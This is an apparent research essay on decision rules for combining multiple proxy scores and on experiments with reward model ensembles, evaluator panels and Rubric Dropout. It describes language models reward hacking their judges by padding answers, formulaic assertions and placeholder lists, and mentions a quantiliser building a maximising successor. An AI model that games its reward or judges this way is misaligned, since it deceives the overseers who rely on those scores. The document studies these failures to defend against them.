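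As long as at least one proxy doesn't overrate an outcome, the outcome's true value is at least as high as its minimum score, but may be lower than its mean score. The chooser doesn't need to know which proxy that is, and it can differ between outcomes.

But under the minimum rule, a low score on any one proxy can rule out an outcome, even if the proxy is bad. Suppose somebody adds a fourth proxy that is pure noise, with very low scores of 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for D. These are now each outcome's lowest scores, so they alone determine the choice, and the rule selects A, the outcome it was supposed to guard against. The rule also ignores everything except the lowest score, so on the original three proxies it ranks B above an outcome that scores 10, 10 and 5.9.

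Judging options by a low score other than the lowest weakens the veto. *Quantile Maximization* describes a family of decision rules that judge an action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, from the worst case to the best. With ten proxies, using the second-lowest score means that any one proxy can be very wrong in either direction without determining the choice. With only three proxies, the second-lowest score is the median, so the rule picks A and the 2 has no effect.

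### Rules between the mean and the minimum

A variance penalty subtracts a weighted measure of the disagreement between an outcome's scores from their mean. The reasoning is that when proxies disagree about an outcome, at least one of them must be wrong, so the chooser should trust the mean less. The scores don't determine the right weight, and the choice can depend on it. With the outcomes above, the rule picks A for weights below about 0.03, D for weights from there up to about 0.19, and B for higher weights.

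The penalty can also lower an outcome's overall score when one of its proxy scores rises. At a weight of 0.5, an outcome that scores 5, 5 and 5 gets 5, while one that scores 5, 5 and 10 gets 6.67 − 2.78 = 3.89. The second outcome therefore ranks lower, even though it matches the first on two proxies and scores higher on the third.

Under soft maximin, raising any score always raises the total. The exponential makes low scores count for much more than high ones, and β sets how much more. As β approaches zero the rule becomes the mean, and as β grows it approaches the minimum. For small β it is nearly the same as a variance penalty with weight β/2. In this example it picks A up to a β of about 0.05, D up to about 0.35, and B above that. So β has to be chosen too, and at high values a single low score is again nearly enough to rule out an option.

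The geometric mean has no such setting. It multiplies the scores, so a given percentage improvement counts equally on any proxy. Going from 2 to 3 on one is worth as much as going from 6 to 9 on another. Low scores therefore pull the result down a lot, though the lowest one doesn't determine it alone. But a score of zero makes the product zero whatever the others are, and a score just above zero reduces it nearly as much.

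### Floors, Pareto filtering and regret

A floor on every score suits pass-or-fail requirements, such as legal limits. It is easy to explain, and it allows ordinary trade-offs among the outcomes that pass. The result depends on where the chooser sets the floor. In the example, a floor of 2 selects A, a floor of 5 selects D, a floor of 5.5 leaves only B, and a floor of 7 rules out every outcome. An outcome just below the floor is rejected, even though measurement error might have put it there.

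Pareto filtering uses no weights or floors. It removes an outcome only if some other outcome is at least as good on every proxy and better on at least one. A, B and D all remain, because each scores higher than each of the others on at least one proxy. With more proxies, the filter removes fewer outcomes. Among 100 random candidates with independent scores, on average about 5 remain with two proxies, 14 with three and 44 with five.

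The filter also protects poorly against the errors that optimisation finds, because it always keeps an option that alone has the highest score on any one proxy. Answer C had the highest score on the first proxy and the lowest on the second. Pareto filtering would have kept it and removed the ordinary answer B, which was a better answer than C but scored below A on both proxies.

Minimax regret limits how much the chooser would lose if any one proxy turned out to be the right one. For each proxy, an outcome's regret is the best available score minus its own, and the rule picks the outcome whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks D, which is never more than 2 points below the best score on any proxy. But the choice also depends on which other outcomes are available. If we add an outcome that scores 1, 1 and 9, D's regret on the third proxy rises to 4 and B's to only 3, so the rule switches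 to B. Nobody would choose the new outcome, and its 9 may well be an error. A long search turns up more errors of this kind, and each can change the best score used to calculate every other outcome's regret.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

All these rules except Pareto filtering compare or add scores from different proxies, which makes sense only if a point means the same on each. Suppose the third proxy's scores are left unconverted on a 100-point scale, so that A has 10, 10 and 20, B has 7, 7 and 60, and D has 8, 8 and 50. The mean now picks B and the minimum picks A, the reverse of their earlier choices.

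The geometric mean still picks D, because multiplying one proxy's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten. But its choice can depend on where the scale starts. Adding 20 points to every score gives products of 19,800 for A, 18,954 for B and 19,600 for D, so it picks A. With the mean and minimax regret, adding a constant to one proxy's scores doesn't affect the choice, but changing that proxy's units can.

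A common way to put proxies on the same scale is to subtract each proxy's average score on ordinary outcomes and divide by its standard deviation. This gives the proxies equal spread, but not necessarily equal importance. If a proxy's scores barely vary, the division magnifies its noise. Another method is to fix a minimum and a maximum for each proxy and measure how far along that range an outcome lies, but somebody has to choose those limits.

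### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for most countries, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. UNDP switched to the geometric mean that year so that a high score in one dimension would make up less for a low score in another, according to its *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010).

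The change looked modest in the averages. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's index was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, was answering critics who thought the new formula made Africa look worse than it should.

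Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, looked instead at the trade-offs. Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, the 2010 formula gives this price as

Y × ln(Y/Y_min) / (L − L_min),

where Y is annual income per head, L is life expectancy, and the minimums are $163 and 20 years. Zimbabwe, the poorest country, had an income barely above $163, so the logarithm was close to zero. Ravallion put the price there at $0.51. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and shortened the average life by a year would have counted as progress. In the richest countries the price was about $9,000.

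The geometric mean caused most of this. With the same minimums and maximums, the arithmetic mean would have priced a year of life in Zimbabwe at roughly $18, which is still very low. Ravallion found that switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries. The geometric mean is meant to protect whatever is scarcest, and income counted as scarcest in Zimbabwe because it was the dimension closest to its assigned zero. A lower minimum for income would have raised the price considerably.

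Rodríguez had already replied to the general complaint. He argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so its trade-offs shouldn't be read as the value of a life. This is a fair defence of an index that only describes countries. It would not work if a government set out to maximise the index, because the trade-offs would then determine what the government did.

An index can sensibly use one rule within a dimension and another between dimensions. UNDP kept the geometric mean for combining health, education and income. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) works through Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, against 0.525 for the arithmetic mean. Within education, UNDP still takes the arithmetic mean of children's expected schooling and adults' actual schooling. Many poor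 countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to educate their children, and UNDP thinks gains in children's schooling should be able to make up fully for the adults' lack of it.

The notes also cap income at $75,000 per person, so anything above that adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries exceeded the cap in 2023.

### Stopping each score where it stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to training a language model. The experiments, from 2023, trained GPT-2, already an old and small model by then, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched what the person in the transcript had said, allowing for synonyms. The other was a classifier that checked whether the line had the same intent, such as asking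 a question or giving information.

The researchers first trained models on each proxy alone. Both proxies led to overoptimisation. Past a certain proxy score, which the researchers call the "proxy point", a separate quality score began to fall. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both proxy scores together. It peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, and these values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

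They attribute the difference to correlation between the proxies. Training on one of two correlated proxies also raises the other, so some of the damage at the turning point found for one proxy alone may come from the other. That threshold may therefore be wrong when both proxies are in use. The joint thresholds did work better than the separate ones, and the explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the correlation to test it.

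The next step was to train a model to reach those thresholds and stop. The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original one while requiring each proxy's average score to equal its threshold. It did this by maximising

closeness to the original model + Σ μ_i (v_i − θ_i),

where v_i is the average score on proxy i, θ_i is its threshold, and μ_i is a weight that changes during training. While a score is below its threshold, its weight rises and training pushes harder on it. Once the score passes the threshold, the weight falls and can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. An ordinary weighted sum has fixed weights, so it goes on rewarding a proxy long after the proxy has stopped tracking quality.

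This version finished with the highest quality score, slightly ahead of one that only required each proxy to reach its threshold. The second version's intent score drifted past 0.48, which may explain the gap. A third version maximised the weighted sum with ceilings on both scores, and did worse because its training was unstable. The comparison with ordinary training was reasonably fair, since the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose its weights and ten to find the thresholds. The version with fixed targets also held up better when they trained for three times as long.

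The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimisation back. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the thresholds within a single training run, which saved a lot of computation. They caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

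The method needs some access to the true value, or a stand-in for it, to find where each proxy stops helping. Here the stand-in was an average of six automatic measures of wording and variety, which the researchers chose because both proxies would show overoptimisation against it. The experiment therefore shows that thresholds can work when overoptimisation is present and measurable, but it gives little evidence about how people would have rated the conversations.

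### Quantilisation

A chooser who can't locate the turning points can limit the search. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to do this, quantilisation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and samples at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the highest-scoring action.

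With the three answers from the first worked example, q = 0.1 means sampling from the top tenth of the model's normal output. Answer C fills the first 2 percentage points and answer A the other 8, so the quantiliser returns C a fifth of the time and average quality is 0.80. At q = 0.51, average quality is 0.88, which is better than best-of-K selection's peak of 0.844. At q = 0.02, the quantiliser always returns C.

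Sampling from the top fraction q limits expected harm even when the chooser knows nothing about what could go wrong. It makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which represents ordinary behaviour. Expected harm that the proxy misses is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under ordinary behaviour. Best-of-K selection has a similar guarantee, with K in place of 1/q. Both limits depend on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, sampling with q = 0.01 carries a risk of at most one in ten thousand.

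*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the same idea, proposes setting q according to how reliable the proxy is. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* starts from a bound on the proxy's error in normal cases, which a chooser can estimate from examples kept out of the proxy's training. Suppose the average size of the error is at most ε across the base distribution. Then under the quantiliser it is at most ε/q, and the average true value is at least

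average proxy score in the top fraction q − ε/q.

A smaller q raises both the first term and the amount subtracted. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and ε is 0.1, q = 18% gives the best guarantee, a true value 0.90 standard deviations above the average proxy score. With ε = 0.01, the best q is about 2.6% and the guaranteed value is 1.94 standard deviations above that average. A tenfold improvement in the proxy therefore allows a much more selective search but only about doubles the guaranteed gain.

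Quantilisation combines easily with thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores every state of its environment, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. A few states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is high but their true reward is not. An agent that maximises observed reward may choose one of them. If 100 states pass the threshold and 2 are corrupt, an agent choosing at random picks a corrupt one 2% of the time.

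With several proxies, the chooser can set a floor on each and pick at random among the candidates that clear them all. A candidate that scores far above the floors is then no more likely to be chosen than one that just passes, so exaggerating a score beyond its floor brings no advantage. The share of ordinary candidates that pass all the floors corresponds to q. Floors that look mild individually can combine into strong selection. If each of three independent floors lets through 20% of ordinary candidates, only 0.8% pass all three, and the bound on harm is 125 times the ordinary level.

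Choosing at random also means giving up the best candidates along with the most suspicious ones. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* says that the limit on capability would tempt people to bypass it, and that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises. The base distribution is also hard to specify for a task that no person has done. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

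### Does uncertainty justify a worst-case rule?

Many of these rules give up some expected value for safety. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that a chooser who models the uncertainty properly doesn't need to. If each of the three proxies is equally likely to be the right measure of value, an option's expected value is the mean of its scores, and A has the highest. Someone who feels uneasy about A presumably thinks that a true value of 2 should count for less than 2, and they should say how much less. If any value below 5 carries an additional loss of c, A's expected value drops by c/3, and D overtakes it when c exceeds 1.

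Diminishing returns can also justify a cautious rule. If the proxies measure separate goods, and the benefit of each is the logarithm of its score, then maximising total benefit gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. An exponential benefit curve gives soft maximin. Maximising ordinary expected value can therefore lead to a cautious choice, provided the value function includes the reason caution is worthwhile.

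Armstrong compares such a model with the minimum in a more general setting. Some variables are ordinary goods, which people can trade off against one another. Others may be necessary conditions, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the goods are worthless. The chooser doesn't know which of the N possible conditions are real. If n of them are, letting any one of the N fail destroys about n/N of the goods' expected value. When that fraction is tiny, a large enough benefit may justify the risk.

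An agent that maximizes the minimum score refuses the risk whatever the fraction. Even if only one of a trillion trillion possible conditions is real, it treats all of them as real. It does even worse when one condition has already failed, giving up almost any amount of ordinary good for a tiny chance of repairing the failure, because nothing else can raise the lowest score. Armstrong thinks that anyone with a good reason to expect maximizing the minimum to do better could build that reason into the expected-value model and get its benefit without these losses.

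He concedes, however, that no form of averaging helps if the model omits a variable that matters or treats a necessary condition as an ordinary good. He doesn't claim to have fully proved the argument, and he allows that a crude minimum might be safer in practice, because people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences.

A reply to the post raises a harder case, in which an opponent has laid landmines along a driver's possible routes. If the driver can't predict where the mines are, guessing probabilities is dangerous, because the opponent will have put the mines wherever the driver is likely to go. With two routes and one mine, a driver who reasons to a definite choice may hit the mine every time, while one who tosses a coin hits it half the time wherever the opponent puts it. The driver finds the coin-toss strategy by considering the worst case.

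A Bayesian can describe the result afterwards as a best response to a mine that is equally likely to be on either route. But those probabilities came from worst-case reasoning, and a Bayesian who held them would be indifferent between the routes and have no reason to toss the coin. The example is relevant to proxies because a hard search, somewhat like the opponent, finds places where the chooser's model is wrong.

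Worst-case rules also depend on a model, because someone must decide which worst cases to consider. A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that almost any way of restraining an optimiser, even a penalty on KL divergence, is the best response to some set of possible errors. It is therefore more useful to ask which errors are realistic, though we can't settle that by argument alone.

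Armstrong's approach seems better when the chooser can describe the trade-offs and the search is mild. With a bridge or a budget, people usually know roughly how bad a shortfall would be, and a rule that uses only the lowest score would ignore that knowledge. The approach becomes less appealing as the search intensifies, because the result then depends on the model's accuracy where nobody has checked it. Setting a floor on each score, then doing a limited search among the outcomes that pass, requires less knowledge than a complete value function and ignores less of it than the lowest-score rule, but the chooser still needs a way to set the floors.

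## Experiments with groups of reward models

Choosing between these rules requires some knowledge of how real proxies go wrong, which the proxies' scores can't provide. Researchers have therefore tested the rules on groups of reward models, called ensembles. Most experiments follow Gao and colleagues in using a larger reward model as the gold judge, but two from 2026 use mathematics problems with known answers.

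### Five reward models with different random seeds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* as the first study of whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge marked the better one. The researchers then trained five proxies on these labels. Their main results come from proxies with 44 million parameters, but they also tried 7 million and 1.3 billion.

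All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers reversed the same 25% of the labels for all five proxies, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate or more.

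The study compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty, using best-of-K selection with K as high as 12,500. All three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% in gold score when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. None of the rules led to overoptimisation with correct labels. With some labels wrong, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by the minimum or the variance penalty did not. A reward score has no natural zero, so these percentages don't measure how much better a reader would have found the answers.

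Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. On their own, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during training. When the model trained on the mean, the variance between the proxies' scores almost tripled with correct labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When a variance penalty was added with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. Training on the mean had apparently pushed the model towards answers that some proxies scored much higher than others did. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

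As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge both labelled the training data and scored the final results, so the gold score would not have shown a flaw that the proxies had learned from the gold judge's labels.

### Reward models that differ from pretraining onwards

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences to investigate how different the members of an ensemble need to be. A reward model is first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on examples of the task. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed and therefore the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five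 whose members differed from pretraining onwards, or only in fine-tuning.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed with people on 71.4% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation between models of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed more when one of them was used to select answers. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 higher on average than a single draw. Other models with the same pretraining scored those picks 1.96 higher, and models with different pretraining scored them only 1.68 higher. This suggests that models with the same pretraining share some of the errors that inflate the scores of selected summaries.

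Eisenstein and colleagues had to correct the reward models' scores before combining them. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model can add its own arbitrary constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt. These constants don't change how the answers rank by mean score, but they can determine which model's score is the minimum. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

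The next table shows how often an answer selected by 3-billion-parameter reward models beat one from the unoptimised model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the answers.

| Scores used | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
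| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Groups of reward models with different pretraining did better under every rule for combining scores. The mean did slightly better than the more cautious rules, whereas Coste and colleagues had found otherwise with noisy labels. The exception was summaries with smaller reward models, where the cautious rules did better. At the smallest size, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean won 73.1% of comparisons, while the mean alone won 72.1%.

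The evaluator and the proxies were trained on the same preference data, so their errors may have been related. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with a different evaluator, PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles again did better than single reward models on both tasks. Using ensemble members with different pretraining gave a further statistically significant gain on summaries but not on dialogue.

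Reinforcement learning again did more damage than selection. The next table gives the first evaluator's average dialogue score when the smallest reward models provided the training signal and each ensemble averaged its members' scores. A lower KL penalty allows stronger optimisation.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
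| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble with different pretraining held up best, but its score also fell at the lowest penalty. With larger reward models, the scores of such ensembles did not fall over the range tested. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimisation than the first evaluator did, probably because the first evaluator shared some of the proxies' errors.

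### Exploits that the ensemble missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained models' outputs and found five patterns that the ensembles had failed to prevent. In dialogue, about half the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. In a third task, the reward models scored whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. These summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong but were also less informative.

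The preference data partly explains the long summaries and the copying, because people had slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more. Training exaggerated both tendencies far beyond the data. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The researchers report that the share of answers with lists rose to about half for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble that averaged all five. Taking the minimum score might therefore have limited the lists somewhat, but the mean was the only way of combining the models for which the researchers tracked these habits.

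They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If all the members overrate an extremely long summary by the same amount, a variance penalty has no effect, and the minimum score is as inflated as the mean.

### Cheaper versions

Running five reward models takes roughly five times the memory and computation of running one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single network three separate scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores. The network had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold judge had 6.7 billion. This network did about as well as three complete reward models and took less memory and computation to train and run. That is a little surprising, since the three scores come from almost the same network.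 But the three complete models also came from one pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show that extra scoring layers can replace models with different pretraining.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed another way to save computation, called WARM. It fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their parameters into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than any one of them. The reward models therefore can't differ in their pretraining. The merged model also gives only one score, so the chooser can't take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them.

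In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty and WARM, using 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold judge. They also tested their own method, which trains several specialised parts within a reward model and then merges them. With a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early in reinforcement learning and then collapsed. Fu and Xue's method generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or the ensembles, though its score also fell after peaking. This is weak evidence against WARM, because Fu and Xue were comparing it with their own method and tested only one model size.

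They also checked how often each rule picked the answer that people had judged more helpful. The mean did so 55.0% of the time, the minimum 54.8% and the variance penalty 54.6%, so the choice among these three rules hardly mattered. The single reward model did so 44.6% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from chance and makes it an odd baseline.

### A panel whose score rose while accuracy fell

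In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They could check their results against the true answers. An evaluator model read each solution without seeing the correct answer and judged whether the solution's answer was right. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

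At first this worked very well, even when the model served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer excessively or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion without deriving it.

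The researchers then used a panel of four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

The reward was the average of the four logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the probabilities. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gave it 0.01, the geometric mean would be 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary mean. A single confident objection would have lowered the reward a lot, so the collapse suggests that such objections became rare. Using the lowest of the four probabilities might have worked for longer, but the experiment didn't test this. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained, so only three were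 separate from it.

A small number of known answers helped more than the extra evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator's prompt included the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. This fits Proposition 4, since the known answers gave the evaluator an outside standard that more evaluations from similar models could not provide.

### An audit of all 31 panels from five judges

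Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that five reward models can form, from single judges to the full group, so that their comparison of panel sizes wouldn't depend on which judges were included. Three of the judges were versions of DeBERTa, and the other two were built on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems. The researchers kept 120 problems for the final comparison and used the rest to fit the rules and estimate errors.

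On average, the full panel selected a correct solution more often than single judges did, by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers in 120. The panel had a much clearer effect on overstatement, which it reduced by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

The next table shows how the combining rules performed with all five judges and 32 candidates.

| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
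| --- | --- |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |
| CARE, a statistical model of the judges' shared biases | 11 |
| Single judge that did best on separate problems | 9 |

None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The three that scored 13 solved one more problem than it did, and the 95% interval for the weighted rules' advantage runs from two problems behind to five ahead. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 44, so every rule missed most of the available gain. The mean overstated the quality of the solution it picked less than any other rule except the fitted weights, which may have overstated it slightly less.

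The audit covers only one task, and its generator solved 3% of items. For 59% of the problems, none of the 32 solutions was correct, so the choice of rule could not affect the result. An experiment with so few correct answers can easily miss a real difference between rules.

In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab used two generators and a held-out reward model to stand in for true value. When choosing the best of 32 candidates, a panel of four judges overstated the winner's quality less than a single judge did, by 33% less with one generator and 46% less with the other. The quality lost by not picking the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive because they compared only one specific panel with one specific judge. Both audits suggest that a panel improves the estimate of the winner's quality more than the choice of winner.

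### Why cautious rules did better in 2023 than in 2026

The search in the audit was much less intense than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The audit selected the best of 32 candidates, which moves the distribution by about 2.5 nats. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 candidates, or 8.4 nats, and the mean began to fail with noisy labels in searches this intense. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 candidates, or 3.2 nats, and found the mean as good as anything else.

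Suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a mistake in one of five proxies, adding 10 points to that proxy's score. The mean rises by 2 points, which may be enough for the answer to win, while the minimum barely changes. Only 3% of searches over 32 candidates include such an answer, so choosing by the mean and choosing by the minimum will usually do about equally well at that size, but a search over 12,500 candidates will almost certainly include one.

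Cautious rules also need proxies that make large mistakes on different answers. When all the labels were correct, Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation from averaging the proxies' scores, even with 12,500 candidates, so a cautious rule had none to prevent. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, each proxy probably became more erratic, and with different seeds the proxies didn't all go wrong on the same answers.

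The proxies in the 2023 experiment were also about equally good, since they differed only in their random seeds. The lowest of five such scores is no less trustworthy than the others. The audit's judges were different kinds of model, and taking the minimum across such a group means that a low score from the worst judge is enough to reject a good answer.

The dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues may show the same problem. With the smallest reward models and the lowest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the score of the ensemble whose models differed in fine-tuning from 0.04 to 0.24, but lowered the score of the ensemble whose models differed in pretraining from 1.22 to 0.64. More varied models may disagree about good answers as well as bad ones, which would make a penalty for disagreement more harmful. The summarisation task showed the same pattern with smaller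 differences, but the pattern could still be due to chance variation between training runs.

The audit also doesn't rule out a useful advantage for the cautious rules. At the upper end of the interval, they would get five more correct answers than the mean's 12, an improvement of about 40%. The audit therefore gives no reason to prefer a cautious rule in a short search, but it provides little evidence about a long one.

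All these reward models are small by the standards of 2026. Within the range tested, the benefit of an ensemble did not disappear as the models grew. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, averaging models with different pretraining raised the win rate on summaries by 3.6 percentage points at 220 million parameters and by 4.7 at 3 billion. Much larger reward models should make fewer mistakes, but they might share more of those that remain, since Kohli found that the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same items.

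## Changing or concealing the criteria during optimisation

The ensembles in these experiments scored answers by the same standard throughout training. If a model learns a trick that satisfies a fixed standard, the trick earns the same reward at every later step, so training keeps reinforcing it. One possible defence is to vary the standard, so that each criterion counts only some of the time. Exam boards do something similar when they publish a syllabus but set new questions each year.

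### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of separate criteria on which a judge marks an answer. Developers use rubrics to train language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice. The judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Write s_k = 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. The reward is then

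R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria require facts, such as the usual range of one to four years. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity" or a section titled "Upper Age Limit", which a model could include without knowing anything about the condition. Rubrics also share generic criteria, such as clear language and good organisation. A model may satisfy the organisation criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, regardless of the summary's content.

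### A training run with no defence

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, first trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics in the ordinary way, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much per word, which made it too expensive to use for every answer in training.

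Both judges' scores rose at first. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. By step 600, judged by the gold judge's verdicts, the training judge was wrongly accepting 41.5% of the test criteria and wrongly rejecting only 2.5%.

A model trained on science rubrics declined much further. Its gold score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, its answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

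A gold judge that was too strict by a constant amount could not have caused these falls. But the judge may have penalised the new style of answer more than a physician would, which could explain part of the decline. The researchers collected no human ratings to check this. Still, the placeholder lists suggest that at least some of the decline was real.

### Removing criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes only the reward. At each training step, it randomly removes a fraction f of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always leaves at least three, and calculates the weighted share from the rest. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging. Every test uses the full rubric. The name comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

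The training algorithm, GRPO, draws 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. All 16 answers therefore have to be scored on the same selection of criteria. Suppose two answers meet the same 6 criteria out of 10, but the method scores each on its own random five. The first could get 5 out of 5 and the second 1 out of 5, and training would favour the first even though it was no better.

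Sharing the selection also means that the number the method divides the scores by doesn't affect the advantages. Dividing all 16 scores by the same total weight scales their mean and standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Removing a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same thing. In the elbow rubric, three criteria concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. Removing 8 of the 16 criteria at random removes all three with probability

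(8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 10%.

The other 90% of the time, at least one of the near-duplicate criteria remains and still rewards a statement about the upper age limit. More generally, if each criterion is removed independently with probability f, all r near-duplicates disappear with probability f^r.

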